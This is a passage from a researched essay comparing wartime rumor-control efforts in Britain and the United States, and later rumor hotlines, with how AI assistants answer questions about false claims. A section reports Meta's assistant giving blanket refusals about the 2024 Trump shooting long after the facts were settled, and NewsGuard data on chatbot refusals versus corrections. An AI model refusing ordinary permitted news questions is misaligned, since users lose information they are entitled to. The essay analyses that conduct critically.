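The OWI expected readers to notice that the sentence stays the same while the name of the accused group changes. If people say this about Baptists as readily as about Jews, the charge probably comes from a habit of blaming somebody, not from anything Jews have done. The list is supposed to make readers think about the accusation, whereas a separate denial about Jews and money leaves them thinking about Jews and money.

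The idea is clever, but the list doesn't show that any of the charges is false. Farm incomes and corporate profits did rise during the war, and a reader who learned to dismiss the whole list would also dismiss a fair complaint that a contractor was overcharging the Army. Another reader, who had suspected only the British, would now have seven others to suspect. A third might find the charge silly when it is made against Baptists but still believe it about Catholics.

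The OWI did not report trying the list on readers. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, tested a loosely related method on the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets. They asked some senders to compare their tweets with online attacks they had faced themselves. Other senders got one of two different appeals to a minority's point of view, a plain expression of disapproval, or no reply.

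Among senders who got no reply, 5.1 percent deleted the tweet, compared with 6.6 percent of those who got a disapproving reply. That difference could be chance. Across the three appeals combined, 8.7 percent deleted it. The appeal that used a comparison with the sender's own experience did slightly better than the other two, but that could also be chance. An invitation to compare may therefore work better than a scolding. Still, more than nine in ten senders deleted nothing, and those who did delete the tweet may have kept their opinions.

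The OWI wanted community campaigns against the causes of hatred, which it did not expect the list to cure. That was sensible, but of little use to an editor who had to deal with a rumor that afternoon. But the OWI thought information could still work on people who repeated a hate rumor thoughtlessly and felt no strong hatred themselves. By 1954 Allport thought much the same.

### Why not blame the enemy

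The OWI advised against overemphasizing the enemy's part in rumors because people who hear that Axis agents are behind local gossip may conclude that the enemy is too clever to beat. They may also start listening to enemy shortwave broadcasts because they assume everyone else already does. The OWI preferred to say that a rumor played into the enemy's hands, which leaves open who started it.

The office had been less careful earlier. According to an October 1942 newspaper report cited by the Oregon Secretary of State, the OWI claimed to trace most of the rumors it was fighting to "Radio Station Debunk", a Berlin shortwave station that pretended to broadcast from the American Midwest. Four months later, officials in London were reading the OWI's finding that rumors had little relation to enemy propaganda.

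Blaming the enemy for a rumor can also lead an investigator to miss its real source. According to the New England Historical Society, American soldiers started the rumor that 90 percent of the women in the Women's Army Auxiliary Corps were prostitutes. An editor could easily have mistaken it for German propaganda meant to discourage recruits, and so missed the resentment toward women doing men's jobs.

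The OWI's preferred wording also has a weakness. A man who says that his rationing board favors its friends may be right. Telling him that he is playing into Hitler's hands insults him and doesn't show him whether the board is honest.

### Whether blanketing works

The OWI didn't support any of this with measurements. Its 4,500 rumors recorded what people said, and it gave no figures on how many believed a story before and after a denial. According to the Library of Congress, its staff filed reports by state and subject, so they might have been able to test roughly whether a story lasted longer in cities with a rumor clinic than in cities without one. Home Intelligence, a second experienced office, endorsed the OWI's view, but its cover note contains no figures either.

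The finding about hate rumors has the same problem. Rumors come and go whether or not anyone denies them, so a collector who sees the draft story fade and the black market story appear can't tell whether a denial contributed to the change.

*Bypassing misinformation without confrontation improves policy support as much as correcting it* (Calabrese and Albarracín, 2023) comes closest to a modern test of this approach. In the largest of its three experiments, with 772 Americans, most participants read an article, based on a retracted study, that linked genetically modified corn to tumors in rodents. Some then read a correction, while others read an article about how modified crops could help save bees, a strategy that Calabrese and Albarracín call bypassing.

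| What participants read | Believed the false claim | Support for restricting modified foods, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, then a correction | 56% | 3.29 |
| False claim, then the article about bees | 81% | 3.27 |
| False claim with no answer to it | 76% | 3.58 |
| No false claim | 59% | 3.08 |

The article about bees reduced support for restrictions as much as the correction did, but most of the people who read it still believed the claim about tumors. (The gap between 81 and 76 percent could be due to chance.) A wartime official who needed blood donors might have accepted that result, since people could believe the Red Cross story and still give blood. But it is a poor result for someone who wanted to know whether the story was true. Lee and Albarracín likewise recommend choosing a method by its purpose, because beliefs predict behavior only weakly. The average correlation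 is 0.17, so belief accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in behavior.

Blanketing usually uses facts that are closer to the rumor than a fact about bees is to a rumor about tumors, so the experiment probably understates how much blanketing can change belief. A story about free transfusions, for example, answers the rumor about the Red Cross. But the more closely a fact fits a rumor, the more it reveals the rumor. A headline announcing that soldiers pay nothing for blood will make some readers wonder whether someone has claimed they do.

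The facts can also be so general that nobody connects them with the rumor. According to Mental Floss, the OWI answered racist rumors with material about all Americans being in the fight together. A poster in Oregon's wartime files pairs a picture of a wounded man in bed with the question of whose blood will save him, a Protestant's, a Catholic's or a Jew's. Someone who had heard that Jews were dodging the draft could admire that poster and still believe the rumor, because the poster doesn't mention the draft.

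Later work casts some doubt on blanketing as a response to hate rumors. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Is 'Bypassing' a Better Way to Battle Misinformation?* describes six more experiments in which Granados Samayoa and Albarracín compared bypassing with correction. Bypassing was generally better when people were deciding whether a claim was true, but not when they were forming an attitude, meaning a judgment of whether the claim's subject was good or bad. Once people have an attitude, they judge later claims by it. Those who spread hate rumors usually have one already, so blanketing may have the least advantage with the people who worried the OWI most.

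Sometimes the facts can't be published because the authorities are keeping them secret. In September 1942 a Japanese plane twice bombed forest land in Curry County, Oregon, and did little damage. The authorities closed the area and swore visiting reporters to secrecy. By the summer of 1943, people were saying that Japanese troops had landed on the coast and that three bridges had blown up. An investigation for the state found a persistent belief around Roseburg that "something" had happened, and a good deal of anger that the truth had not come out.

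In such cases, the OWI advised withholding belief until newspapers or radio reported the facts, but reporters in Curry County had promised not to print them.

### An assistant that leads with what is established

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether an army left its wounded behind at a bridge. An answer in the OWI's style might begin by saying that the army evacuated 140 wounded soldiers on Tuesday, and that a Red Cross team that reached the bridge on Wednesday found nobody there. This is a good way to start because a user who reads only the first sentence still learns something true.

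The assistant has less reason than a newspaper to avoid mentioning the claim, because the user has just typed it. The OWI mainly feared that a denial would reach people who had never heard the rumor, which can't happen in a private exchange unless someone shares a screenshot. The assistant can also deny the claim without repeating it by answering "No", whereas newspaper readers wouldn't know what a printed "No" referred to.

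A one-word answer isn't always enough. If the user asked whether the army abandoned its wounded and then lied about it, "No" could apply to either half or to both, so the assistant has to say which part is false.

Leaving the claim unanswered would be worse. A user who asks a yes-or-no question and gets three accurate sentences about the evacuation has to work out the answer alone, and may think the assistant is dodging. Calabrese and Albarracín caution that bypassing may fail when the false claim is already prominent in the user's mind, and a claim the user has just typed surely is. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that discussing a false claim directly with an AI can reduce belief in it, although users gained no lasting skill at judging other claims.

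Blanketing suits a different question, such as "What happened in the war today?" Most people who ask this have not heard the rumor about the wounded at the bridge. If an assistant volunteered a denial to a million of them, it would spread the rumor, as the OWI accused the clinics of doing. It could report the evacuation and leave out the rumor, unless most users would already have heard it.

An assistant would need to adapt the list technique. Suppose a user writes that her uncle keeps saying the Jews are getting rich from the war, and asks if it's true. The assistant could answer no, and explain that Americans in 1943 said the same about farmers, the British, Catholics and Baptists. Examples this old are unlikely to give her new people to resent. It could then tell her who does profit from the war, such as arms manufacturers with published accounts. The OWI's list lacked that last step,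 and without it a reader can't tell a charge that can be checked from one that blames people for their ancestry.

An assistant might be much less effective with the uncle. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) reports a field experiment with 2,664 Twitter users who had posted hateful messages. Replies that a language model tailored to each post did not reduce hate speech and may have increased it, while stock warnings about the consequences of such posts did reduce it. These users had not asked for a reply, and they received one in public from a stranger. The niece did ask, which makes her more like the people the OWI thought facts could still reach, those who might pass on a hate rumor without feeling much hatred themselves.

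## Discouraging talk and declining to answer

The OWI's first rule for citizens was never to repeat a rumor. Britain's Ministry of Information had already tried to persuade the public to follow a similar rule with its Silent Column campaign, which it launched in July 1940. The prime minister announced the campaign's end 12 days later.

### The case for silence

Lord Snell gave the government's summary of the case in the House of Lords on August 1, after the campaign had ended (Hansard, 1940). He said the ministry had always tried to discourage gossip that could inform the enemy, false rumors that could cause panic, and gloomy talk that could lower morale. The ministry intensified its efforts after France collapsed in June and reports reached London that rumors spread deliberately had contributed to the German success.

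The fear was reasonable, because people in a town who hear that enemy tanks are an hour away may flee and block the roads their own army needs, even if the nearest tank is 80 miles off. A printed denial would come too late. Britain expected an invasion that summer, and according to *Careless Talk* (Fox, 2012), General Ismay had reported that rumor did disastrous damage to morale during the evacuation from Dunkirk.

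But silence works much better against some of this talk than against the rest. A sailor who tells nobody when his ship sails keeps the date from the enemy. A woman who keeps a story about parachutists to herself stops it from spreading, but she is still frightened and knows no more than before. In Allport and Postman's terms, silence reduces neither importance nor ambiguity. A man who says he expects Germany to win is giving an opinion rather than passing on a rumor, and a government can hardly stop him without stopping people from discussing the war.

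### The Silent Column

The ministry had warned against careless talk since 1939, often humorously. Its best-known posters, by the cartoonist Fougasse, showed Hitler and Goering eavesdropping on two shoppers. In early July 1940, the new prime minister, Winston Churchill, ordered a stronger campaign.

Duff Cooper, the minister of information, introduced it in a broadcast on July 11. He said that people who spread gloom were "enemies of our side", though probably unintentional ones. The next morning, newspapers carried advertisements inviting readers to join the Silent Column, presumably a play on "fifth column", meaning secret enemy sympathizers at home. They told readers to keep things to themselves and to "make others do the same". They also taught readers to recognize characters such as Mr. Knowall, Miss Leaky Mouth and Mr. Glumpot, and advised anyone who overheard careless talk to write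 it on an old envelope.

That same week, popular newspapers announced that Hitler would invade on Friday, July 19. Home Intelligence recorded in the Ministry of Information's *Daily Report on MORALE* (1940) for July 17 that this had seriously alarmed many people. Some pointed out that a private citizen who made such a prediction could go to prison, and one person asked why nobody told the newspapers to shut up.

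### The prosecutions

The courts had begun punishing people for talk before the advertisements appeared. *Confronting Lord Haw–Haw* describes the case of Sidney House, a 54-year-old clerk at an employment office in Mansfield. On May 30 he told the police that he had heard Lord Haw-Haw, the nickname of a German radio propagandist, threaten that German troops would occupy local schools. The BBC, which transcribed German broadcasts, found no such threat. When the police questioned House again, he admitted that he had only overheard people discussing it as they passed his garden, and that he had named Haw-Haw because the story "would have had more effect" that way.

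In early June, magistrates fined House £10, plus five guineas in costs, for making a statement he knew to be false. The ministry printed a leaflet about the case. It also wanted the public to report such rumors to its Anti-Lies Bureau, and publicizing the punishment of a man who had gone to the police could have discouraged people from doing so.

House had lied about his source, but a regulation of June 11 went further and covered statements likely to cause "alarm and despondency". According to Hansard, Sir John Anderson, the home secretary, assured Parliament that no case could go ahead without the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. Even so, the authorities prosecuted a 74-year-old man for saying he thought Hitler would win. Home Intelligence also heard complaints about the treatment of a Yorkshire councillor, apparently charged for calling the former prime minister, Neville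 Chamberlain, a traitor, and of a man fined for saying the war was being fought to defend dividends.

On July 23 a member of Parliament asked Churchill whether all this belittled the loyalty and intelligence of the British people. Churchill had ordered the Silent Column campaign himself but did not mention this in his reply. According to Hansard, he called the campaign well-meant but said it had looked much less attractive in black and white and had therefore passed into "innocuous desuetude", or harmless disuse.

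Churchill also asked the home secretary to review every sentence imposed for loose or defeatist talk, and to reduce or cancel it where the speaker had meant no harm. "Silly vapourings", he said, were best answered on the spot by the more robust members of the company. The OWI later gave similar advice, to cite the facts promptly, but Churchill relied more on the listeners' spirit than on their information. He refused to withdraw or amend the regulation.

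Soon afterward Anderson put the number of cases under it at 74, according to Hansard. By August 8 he had reduced or remitted the penalties of 13 people. He added that there was no question in any of these cases that the courts had convicted them properly, so the review dealt with how harshly to punish talk and kept the principle that the state could punish it.

Lord Snell conceded on August 1 that the phrase "Silent Column" had not had the desired effect. The ministry went back to the slogans and cartoons it had used before July, which asked people to keep military secrets but left them free to complain.

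### Which of the two did the harm

Home Intelligence tried to find out how many people the Silent Column had upset. According to the Ministry of Information's report for July 26, fewer than 10 percent of workers in one large aircraft factory and fewer than 5 percent of people in one village had heard of the campaign. But the prosecutions were "a general topic of conversation".

The remarks that observers wrote down on July 17 suggest that the courts caused most of the fear. About the prosecutions, people said "I'm afraid to open my mouth" and "You might get hung". The advertisements mostly irritated them: "If we can't talk what can we do?" Nine in ten factory workers had never heard of the advertisements, so the advertisements could not have frightened them directly.

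On July 16, however, the Ministry of Information recorded that social workers and other observers associated the Silent Column with growing suspicion and "unneighbourliness". The advertisements and the prosecutions also made each other worse. Advice to write down a neighbor's remarks, which might otherwise have seemed merely silly, was alarming when magistrates were sending people to prison for what they said. Fox quotes a report that people thought the connection "sinister".

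One factory and one village don't represent all of Britain, and some workers may have seen an advertisement without remembering its name. On July 23 the London observers were still reporting "vigorous protests from all classes". The two findings could both be accurate if the protesters were mainly people who read the newspapers closely, since the press was attacking the ministry that month.

The government's standing fell too, but the Ministry of Information's report for July 23 lists seven causes, two of which are the prosecutions and the Silent Column. The others include tea rationing, confusing official instructions and the decision to give in to Japan over the Burma Road, a supply route to China. Nobody could measure how much each contributed.

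There was also some evidence that the policy worked. Leeds reported on July 17 that people considered the anti-rumor campaign successful, but warned against taking it so far that they became afraid of each other. According to Cambridge, the Silent Column had checked irresponsible talk, and at a factory in Mitcham everyone had become very careful when the war came up. But people who fear prosecution probably stop talking to strangers first, and the ministry's observers were often strangers, so they may have heard fewer rumors at a factory even if just as many were circulating.

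The July 26 report also shows that official silence could not stop news from spreading. In June, German aircraft had sunk the troopship *Lancastria* off France, and the government had withheld the news. Three weeks before the government announced the sinking, people in Leeds were saying that 3,000 men had gone down with the ship. Survivors had told the story in Plymouth, and German radio had broadcast it. The government released the news only after an American newspaper had printed it. People then asked how many other ships had sunk, and more of them turned to the German station at Hamburg for what one official report called "a more correct version".

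A loyal member of the Silent Column would have refused to repeat the story about the *Lancastria*, which was true.

### Assistants that decline to answer

An AI assistant comes closest to silence when it refuses to answer, for example by telling a user who asks about an attack that it can't provide information on it. In a milder form of refusal, the assistant refers the user to an official source without giving an answer of its own.

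After a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally on July 13, 2024, Meta programmed its assistant to answer questions about the shooting with a generic reply that it could not provide any information. *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (Kaplan, 2024), written by the company's vice president for global policy, explains that the assistant's training data predated the shooting and that the first reports were full of confusion and conspiracy theories.

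This policy was sensible for the first hour, but Meta kept it in place long after the basic facts were settled, and Kaplan concedes that the company should have updated the responses sooner. In a small number of cases the assistant answered anyway, sometimes asserting that the shooting had not happened. Trump and Elon Musk took the episode as evidence of censorship, according to Business Insider. A generic refusal gives suspicious users no reason to prefer the mundane explanation, which in this case was that the software was unreliable about recent events.

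Such refusals were once common. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading assistants about false claims in the news and records whether they repeat each claim, correct it or give no answer. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares NewsGuard's results for August 2024 and August 2025. The table adds June and July 2025 from NewsGuard's monthly reports. All figures are rounded.

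| | August 2024 | June 2025 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 28% | 20% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

Between the two Augusts, refusals fell by 31 percentage points, while false answers rose by 17 and corrections by 14. If the assistants' other answers stayed equally good, then out of every 31 questions they had previously refused, they now got 17 wrong and 14 right. Their error rate on these questions was about 55 percent, compared with 26 percent on the questions they had answered in 2024 (18 out of 69). On this estimate, the assistants had tended to refuse harder questions, but their refusals prevented almost as many correct answers as false ones.

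The estimate is rough because NewsGuard tests new claims each month and because developers changed two things at once. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), developers made assistants decline less often and gave them access to the web, where the assistants could find both corrections and propaganda.

Results from the months in between cast doubt on a simple trade-off between refusals and falsehoods. Assistants both refused more often and repeated more falsehoods in June 2025 than in July. Israel and Iran were at war in June, and NewsGuard (2025) attributes that month's results to false claims that spread before accurate reporting was available. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that July was easier because it had fewer fast-moving events. The share of false answers then rose by 15 points from July to August, nearly as much as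 over the whole year. So the difficulty of the month's news probably matters at least as much as assistants' willingness to answer.

Whether assistants improved over the year depends on how one counts refusals. NewsGuard counts them as failures, and by that measure the failure rate fell from 49 to 35 percent. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, which summarizes an earlier NewsGuard audit, groups 144 refusals with 245 corrections as responses without misinformation. By that measure the assistants got worse, since the share of responses without misinformation fell from 82 to 65 percent. A user who needs to know whether to leave a city would prefer NewsGuard's count, while someone who mainly fears that assistants will spread propaganda might prefer the other.

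Refusals were already rare in another test, for which European and North American public broadcasters questioned four assistants in late May and early June 2025. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports 17 refusals in 3,113 questions, or 0.5 percent, down from 3 percent in an earlier BBC round. Errors were still common in January 2026, when the eleven assistants NewsGuard tested repeated false claims more than 28 percent of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The EBU's toolkit for developers lists refusing a legitimate news question as a fault, along with sounding over-confident. One BBC evaluator complained that an assistant had failed to say a simple "we don't know", which counts as an answer and is more useful than a refusal.

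### Where the user goes next

When an assistant declines to answer, the user loses a few seconds but isn't prosecuted, and no advertisement tells the neighbors to write down what the user says. Most of the fear in July 1940 seems to have come from the prosecutions, so there is little reason to expect a chatbot's refusal to make people afraid to speak.

An assistant's refusal to answer is more like the government's silence about the *Lancastria* than like the Silent Column, because someone wants to know what happened and isn't told. The government did know, though, and an assistant may not. People in 1940 turned to survivors, neighbors and German radio. A user today can turn to a search engine, a social network or another assistant, so the value of a refusal depends on whether the next source is better.

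NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) offers a rough comparison between chatbots and search engines. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots corrected the story about three-quarters of the time. They left it entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, so a chatbot that refused these questions would, on average, have sent its users to a worse source.

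The short AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to correct the story most of the time. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for those queries. Removing a summary is also a way of declining to answer, but it leaves the links on the page, and here it was probably an improvement. The test is weaker evidence of how these tools perform in the first hours of an attack, because NewsGuard had already fact-checked all the stories in it.

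Referring people to an official source works when the official decides the answer. The city government knows which shelters are open and which roads it has closed, and an assistant that paraphrases the list may introduce a mistake. Referral works badly for questions about losses and blame, because the official may be a party to the war. In early July 1940, a woman in Leeds with a brother in France who had heard about the sinking of the *Lancastria* would have learned nothing from the government's announcements, and the rumor in her city was closer to the truth.

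## Answering people who ask and repairing the supply of news

People in Leeds passed on the story of the *Lancastria* while British newspapers were not reporting it. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani called this kind of talk "improvised news", the title of his 1966 book. He saw a rumor as a sign that people need to know something that nobody they trust has told them. An official who agrees will spend less time trying to stop the talk and more time finding out what people are asking.

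### Rumor as improvised news

Shibutani's argument in *Rumor* begins with people who have to act but don't know enough. A week after the floods of 1955, people in Port Jervis, New York, heard that a dam was about to break. They had to decide whether to leave, and until they had decided, any report about the dam mattered to them.

His second premise is that people turn to one another when their usual sources, newspapers and officials, provide less news than they want, for example because a flood has cut the roads or a censor is holding back a report. The third premise is that they then reason together. One person brings a report, another doubts it, and someone else remembers a similar case. They drop the details that don't fit and settle on the version that seems most plausible.

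If Shibutani is right, the way to reduce rumors is to supply more news that people trust. He thought that denials usually fail because a story has to be plausible to spread, and that people who know their news is censored want unofficial news even more.

The most plausible version can still be wrong. The German soldiers who invaded Belgium in the First World War had expected no resistance, and the Belgian army's guerrilla tactics shocked them. They sincerely tried to understand what was happening, but they interpreted it through their ideas about the French irregulars of 1870 and wrongly concluded that priests were inciting villagers to murder them and that church towers held machine guns.

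*Rumor* offers some evidence that rumors reach the people who need the information. A story went around a housing project that someone organizing a nursery school there was a communist. Among residents with children aged one to five, 62 percent had heard it, compared with 28 percent of other residents. But parents of small children talk to one another more, so they might have heard any story about the nursery first.

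A larger test came from Memphis, where Iben Browning had predicted a massive earthquake for about December 3, 1990. *Testing Shibutani's Prediction Of Information Seeking Behavior In Rumor* (2001) analyzes a survey of 1,042 randomly chosen households, taken just before that date. People who used official sources were also more likely to use informal ones. Shibutani had predicted this, and it fits his picture of worried people trying every source, but it doesn't show that more official news would have made them talk less. The survey also found that existing local beliefs and people's social networks mattered, and that many households had consulted nobody.

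Hate rumors are the main objection to the theory, since the Office of War Information found that denying them with facts had little effect. *Rumor* itself reports that in Allport and Lepkin's wartime study, people were more likely to believe stories of waste and special privilege if they thought rationing was unfair, had been inconvenienced by shortages, or had no close friends or relatives in combat zones. Two neighbors could read the same newspaper and differ in all these ways, so a lack of news can't be the whole explanation.

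The objection limits the theory but doesn't refute it. For any rumor, officials can ask what published fact would satisfy the people repeating it. For the *Lancastria* there was an obvious one. But no enlistment figures would have satisfied the people who most wanted to believe that Jews were dodging the draft. Officials may still learn about a grievance from such a rumor, but they can't stop it by issuing another bulletin.

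Shibutani did think one method of control worked, convincing people that the enemy had a powerful propaganda machine so that they would blame it for any unwelcome story. The Office of War Information warned editors against something close to this. Shibutani's method would also have taught people in Leeds to disbelieve the sinking of the *Lancastria*, because German radio had reported it.

### The Anti-Lies Bureau

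The Ministry of Information's Anti-Lies Bureau resembled an AI assistant more than any other wartime program did. People wrote in to ask whether a story was true, and the staff checked it and wrote back. The historian Jo Fox describes the Bureau in *Confronting Lord Haw–Haw*, drawing on the surviving letters. The Bureau received hundreds of letters but never kept a count.

The ministry had set up the Bureau in early 1940 to counter German claims abroad. At first it put correct information into general material and avoided what it called "direct denials of idiotic statements", much as the Americans later advised. Then the British public began writing to it about rumors at home, and handling those letters became most of its work.

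A typical letter reported that Lord Haw-Haw had threatened the writer's town. The staff looked for the threat in the BBC's word-for-word transcripts of German broadcasts. They entered the rumor in a logbook and sent a personal reply saying that Haw-Haw had made no such threat and offering other information. The ministry could use the logbooks to see where a story had appeared, how it had changed and how long it had lasted. It passed this information on to other departments and its regional officers, who could answer the rumor locally.

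The Bureau received so many letters that it eventually stopped sending personal replies. Letters peaked in the summer of 1940 and again in the spring of 1942, when Singapore had fallen, news from the Eastern Front was scarce, and German aircraft were bombing historic English cities. During those raids the Bureau had to ask other departments for help.

The questions were mostly local and practical. The chairman of a factory near Morden wrote because workers were saying Haw-Haw had announced that their wages would end. Families who had heard that German stations were reading out prisoners' names asked to see the transcripts, in case a son or husband was named. A woman who had heard that Winchester faced destruction asked for the truth "whatever it is", and said she could "take it".

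From the transcripts, the Bureau could tell her what Haw-Haw had said about Winchester, but not what German bombers would do. Many letter-writers suspected that the government was hiding what it knew about coming raids, and a correct reply about a broadcast would have done little to change their minds.

### Stories Haw-Haw never broadcast

The Bureau mainly found that people were crediting Haw-Haw with stories he had never told. The most persistent stories were about town clocks. In June 1940 people said he had announced that the Darlington town hall clock was two minutes slow, which supposedly proved that he had spies in the town. People told similar stories about clocks in Silvertown, Cambridge and Wolverhampton, about the grandstand at Ascot in 1941, and about Harrogate's town hall in 1942. The BBC's monitors found no broadcasts that matched these stories.

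The Darlington clock was in fact two minutes slow. That probably made the story more believable, because anyone could check the clock, but few people had a transcript to check whether Haw-Haw had mentioned it. A reply that simply called the story false would have been wrong about the clock, and the recipient could have seen the error by looking at it.

People used Haw-Haw's name because it made a story more believable, as Sidney House had admitted to the police. Home Intelligence reported on May 30, 1940, that people believed rumors attributed to him far more readily than others. By September the ministry considered the clock stories trivial compared with newer ones in which he threatened a particular factory or district. In the transcripts he had spoken only in general terms, saying, for example, that a few powerful bombs on Crewe, Rugby and other railway towns would stop the trains.

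These inventions had practical effects. Workers stayed away from factories that Haw-Haw had supposedly named. Dorking planned to exhibit a captured Messerschmitt to raise money for fighter planes. Townspeople petitioned against it because Haw-Haw had supposedly promised to bomb every town that displayed a German aircraft, and the town postponed the exhibition.

### What withheld news did for Haw-Haw

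People took Haw-Haw seriously partly because German radio sometimes correctly reported events that British news left out. Mass-Observation, an organization that recorded everyday conversation, overheard people crediting the broadcasts with "tit-bits of truth" that officials later confirmed. The sinking of the *Lancastria* was a major example, and people who started listening to Hamburg because of it also heard the station's false stories.

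The sinking of the *Lancastria* can't have created his reputation. The BBC had estimated in March 1940 that German propaganda stations had 6 million regular British listeners, and Home Intelligence described the effect of his name before the ship sank. But concealing the sinking gave skeptics a good reason to keep listening. It can't have kept the news from the Germans, who had bombed the ship and were broadcasting the story, though it may have hidden how many men had died.

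Censorship could also stop people who knew the truth from sharing it. In Liverpool, a rumor spread that bombs had flattened McSymonds' Stores, which supplied steamships. The shop was damaged but still trading, and postal censors would not let the firm write to its customers to say so. The rumor reached ports around the world, and the firm lost a great deal of income.

American officials had a similar problem with casualties. They delayed the figures while they notified families, and according to Hall, the delay increased suspicion that the government was hiding its losses. One person in Utah complained that the government was not giving correct information and said that Americans could "take it on the chin", much as the woman from Winchester had said of herself. The government then tried to report as much as possible and to explain openly why it kept some things secret. For example, a newspaper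 can say that it is holding back names until the families know, which tells readers why the names are missing without helping the enemy.

### When the person answering also informs

The Anti-Lies Bureau answered questions, but it also helped prosecute people who passed rumors on. It wrote back to ask for the name and address of someone who had heard the broadcast, the time and wavelength, and some indication of the witness's reliability. It urged correspondents to "trace the culprits". In court, its officials used transcripts of the broadcasts to show that Haw-Haw had never made the claims the accused had repeated.

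Some letter-writers refused to help. A Mrs. Collins said she had no authority to question her neighbors and would "collapse in horror" at the job, although she thought the ministry should appoint someone to do it. At an electrical works in Manchester, managers traced a story to a young record clerk, who may only have been trying to calm her own fears. They gave her a severe talking-to but declined to report her to the police because she was already terrified.

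In May 1942, after the air raids on Bath, a fire watcher there named Frank Carle told people that Haw-Haw had threatened the city again. He said in court that he had wanted to find out whether anyone else had heard it, and to settle his own fears. The court fined him £5 plus costs. If he was telling the truth, he was trying to check the story in the only way most people could, by repeating it to someone else.

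The Office of War Information collected rumors without recording names. Its volunteer listeners, who included dentists and librarians, worked in 42 states, according to the archival catalog SNAC. They sent their reports to Eugene Horowitz in Washington, who filed them by subject. Those subjects roughly show what worried the public. The Library of Congress lists folders for sugar rationing, lost warships, the Aleutians and the government's handling of information.

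The speakers, however, didn't know that anyone was collecting their words. The Library of Congress describes the project as enlisting secret civilian reporters to spy on one another in the name of patriotism, with teachers listening to their own students. A reader objected in the comments that this was nothing like a secret police force, because secret police want names and the listeners didn't record them. He was right about that difference, but a patient can still lose trust in a dentist who reports her remark, even if nobody in Washington learns who she is.

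Leaving out names also gave people only limited protection. At one school, officials avoided asking students their race because of local tensions, but the teacher collected the papers in order and wrote each student's race on them afterward.

### Chicago's Rumor Central

A telephone service avoids the secrecy because people choose to call it. In 1967 Chicago's Commission on Human Relations opened a line called Rumor Central, which other cities studied as a model. Walter Webb of the International City Managers' Association described such a center as a well-publicized number that people could call during racial tension to report incidents and check rumors. Operators tried to put the facts in proportion, for example by saying that there was a disturbance in a small area and that police were already there.

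After the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. in April 1968, riots broke out in more than 100 American cities, including Chicago. *Rumor Central's Value Established* (1968), an editorial in the suburban Chicago newspaper the Daily Herald, reported that Rumor Central received more than 35,000 calls in the following week. Time's *Rampage & Restraint* reported 40,000 in five days. Callers asked whether a mob had lynched two nuns, and whether the Black Power leader Stokely Carmichael had landed from a submarine in Lake Michigan.

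Time reported a staff of 47, plus 35 extra volunteers. If all 82 had worked every day, each would have had to answer nearly 100 calls a day by Time's count of the calls, or about 60 by the newspaper's. They could reassure a caller about the submarine without much research, but they can't have investigated many reports of a fire or shooting on a particular street.

Both publications credited the service with calming the city, and Time suggested that far more than eleven people might have died without it. Neither compared Chicago with similar cities that had no such line, so their praise is only an opinion. The number of calls shows that people wanted information, but not that the answers prevented any violence.

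If the aim was to reach people in the riots, the centers also mostly missed them. CityLab (2015) reports that the centers served mostly white suburban residents who were frightened by events far away, while Black residents relied on neighbors, friends and family. Gary Alan Fine explained to CityLab that people who distrust the government don't call it for the truth, and that people who can see what is happening have less need to call. The service may still have done some good in the suburbs, because callers who learned that no mob was coming had less reason to load a gun.

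Critics of the centers in other cities question their purpose. KUOW's *Seattle officials feared these rumors would start race riots* (2018) argues that Seattle tried to suppress rumors when it should have been dealing with the racism behind the unrest. Pimentel's *Det(riot)ers* (2020) calls the centers a new form of urban surveillance that grew out of the riots. Both criticisms apply to any service that uses people's questions to identify missing news. A city that logs 500 calls about police beatings could respond by improving its statement about the beatings, even though the callers' real complaint is the beatings themselves.

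### Una Hakika

The Sentinel Project, a Canadian organization that works to prevent mass atrocities, later built a service for Kenya's Tana Delta, which had hardly any local news. Massacres there killed an estimated 170 people between August 2012 and January 2013. The violence was between two ethnic groups, the Orma, who mostly herd cattle, and the Pokomo, who mostly farm. The area had no radio station of its own, and residents could follow national politics and still know almost nothing about a village they could see from theirs.

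The service opened in October 2013 under the name Una Hakika, Swahili for "Are you sure?" In *Una Hakika*, Boyd, Green and colleagues (2015) explain how it worked. People reported rumors by text message, by telephone or through one of about 200 trained volunteers. Staff logged each rumor and gave priority to those that might lead to violence. They checked rumors with the police, aid groups or local residents, using more than one source where they could, and sent the answers back.

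They sent sensitive answers only to places that had reported the rumor. If people in village A heard that someone had attacked village B, subscribers in A got the correction, but those in village C did not, because they might not have heard the story. This largely settles the wartime argument over denials, because a text message can go only to people who already know the rumor, whereas the *Herald* had to print the same column for everyone.

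The staff also had to deal with alarming stories that were true. In the summer of 2015, a Pokomo fisherman disappeared near an Orma village, and people said he had been murdered. First Draft's *How Una Hakika helped slow the spread of dangerous rumors in rural Kenya* reports that searchers found his body, with machete wounds, three days after the first report reached the service. The authorities used Una Hakika to share accurate information and appeal for calm. In cases like this, the staff sometimes briefly delayed an answer while they consulted local leaders, and they added context so that people would not exaggerate one killing into a battle as the news spread between villages.

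Some reports were attempts to exploit the service. People in the mainly Pokomo village of Ngao reported that unknown vehicle tracks came from trucks carrying weapons to Kipao, a rival Orma village. Nobody had seen the trucks, and vehicles used that road all the time. Boyd and colleagues think residents sometimes spread such stories to get the police to act against their neighbors, or to get a police camp for their own protection. They still advise investigating every such report, since one made for tactical reasons can be true.

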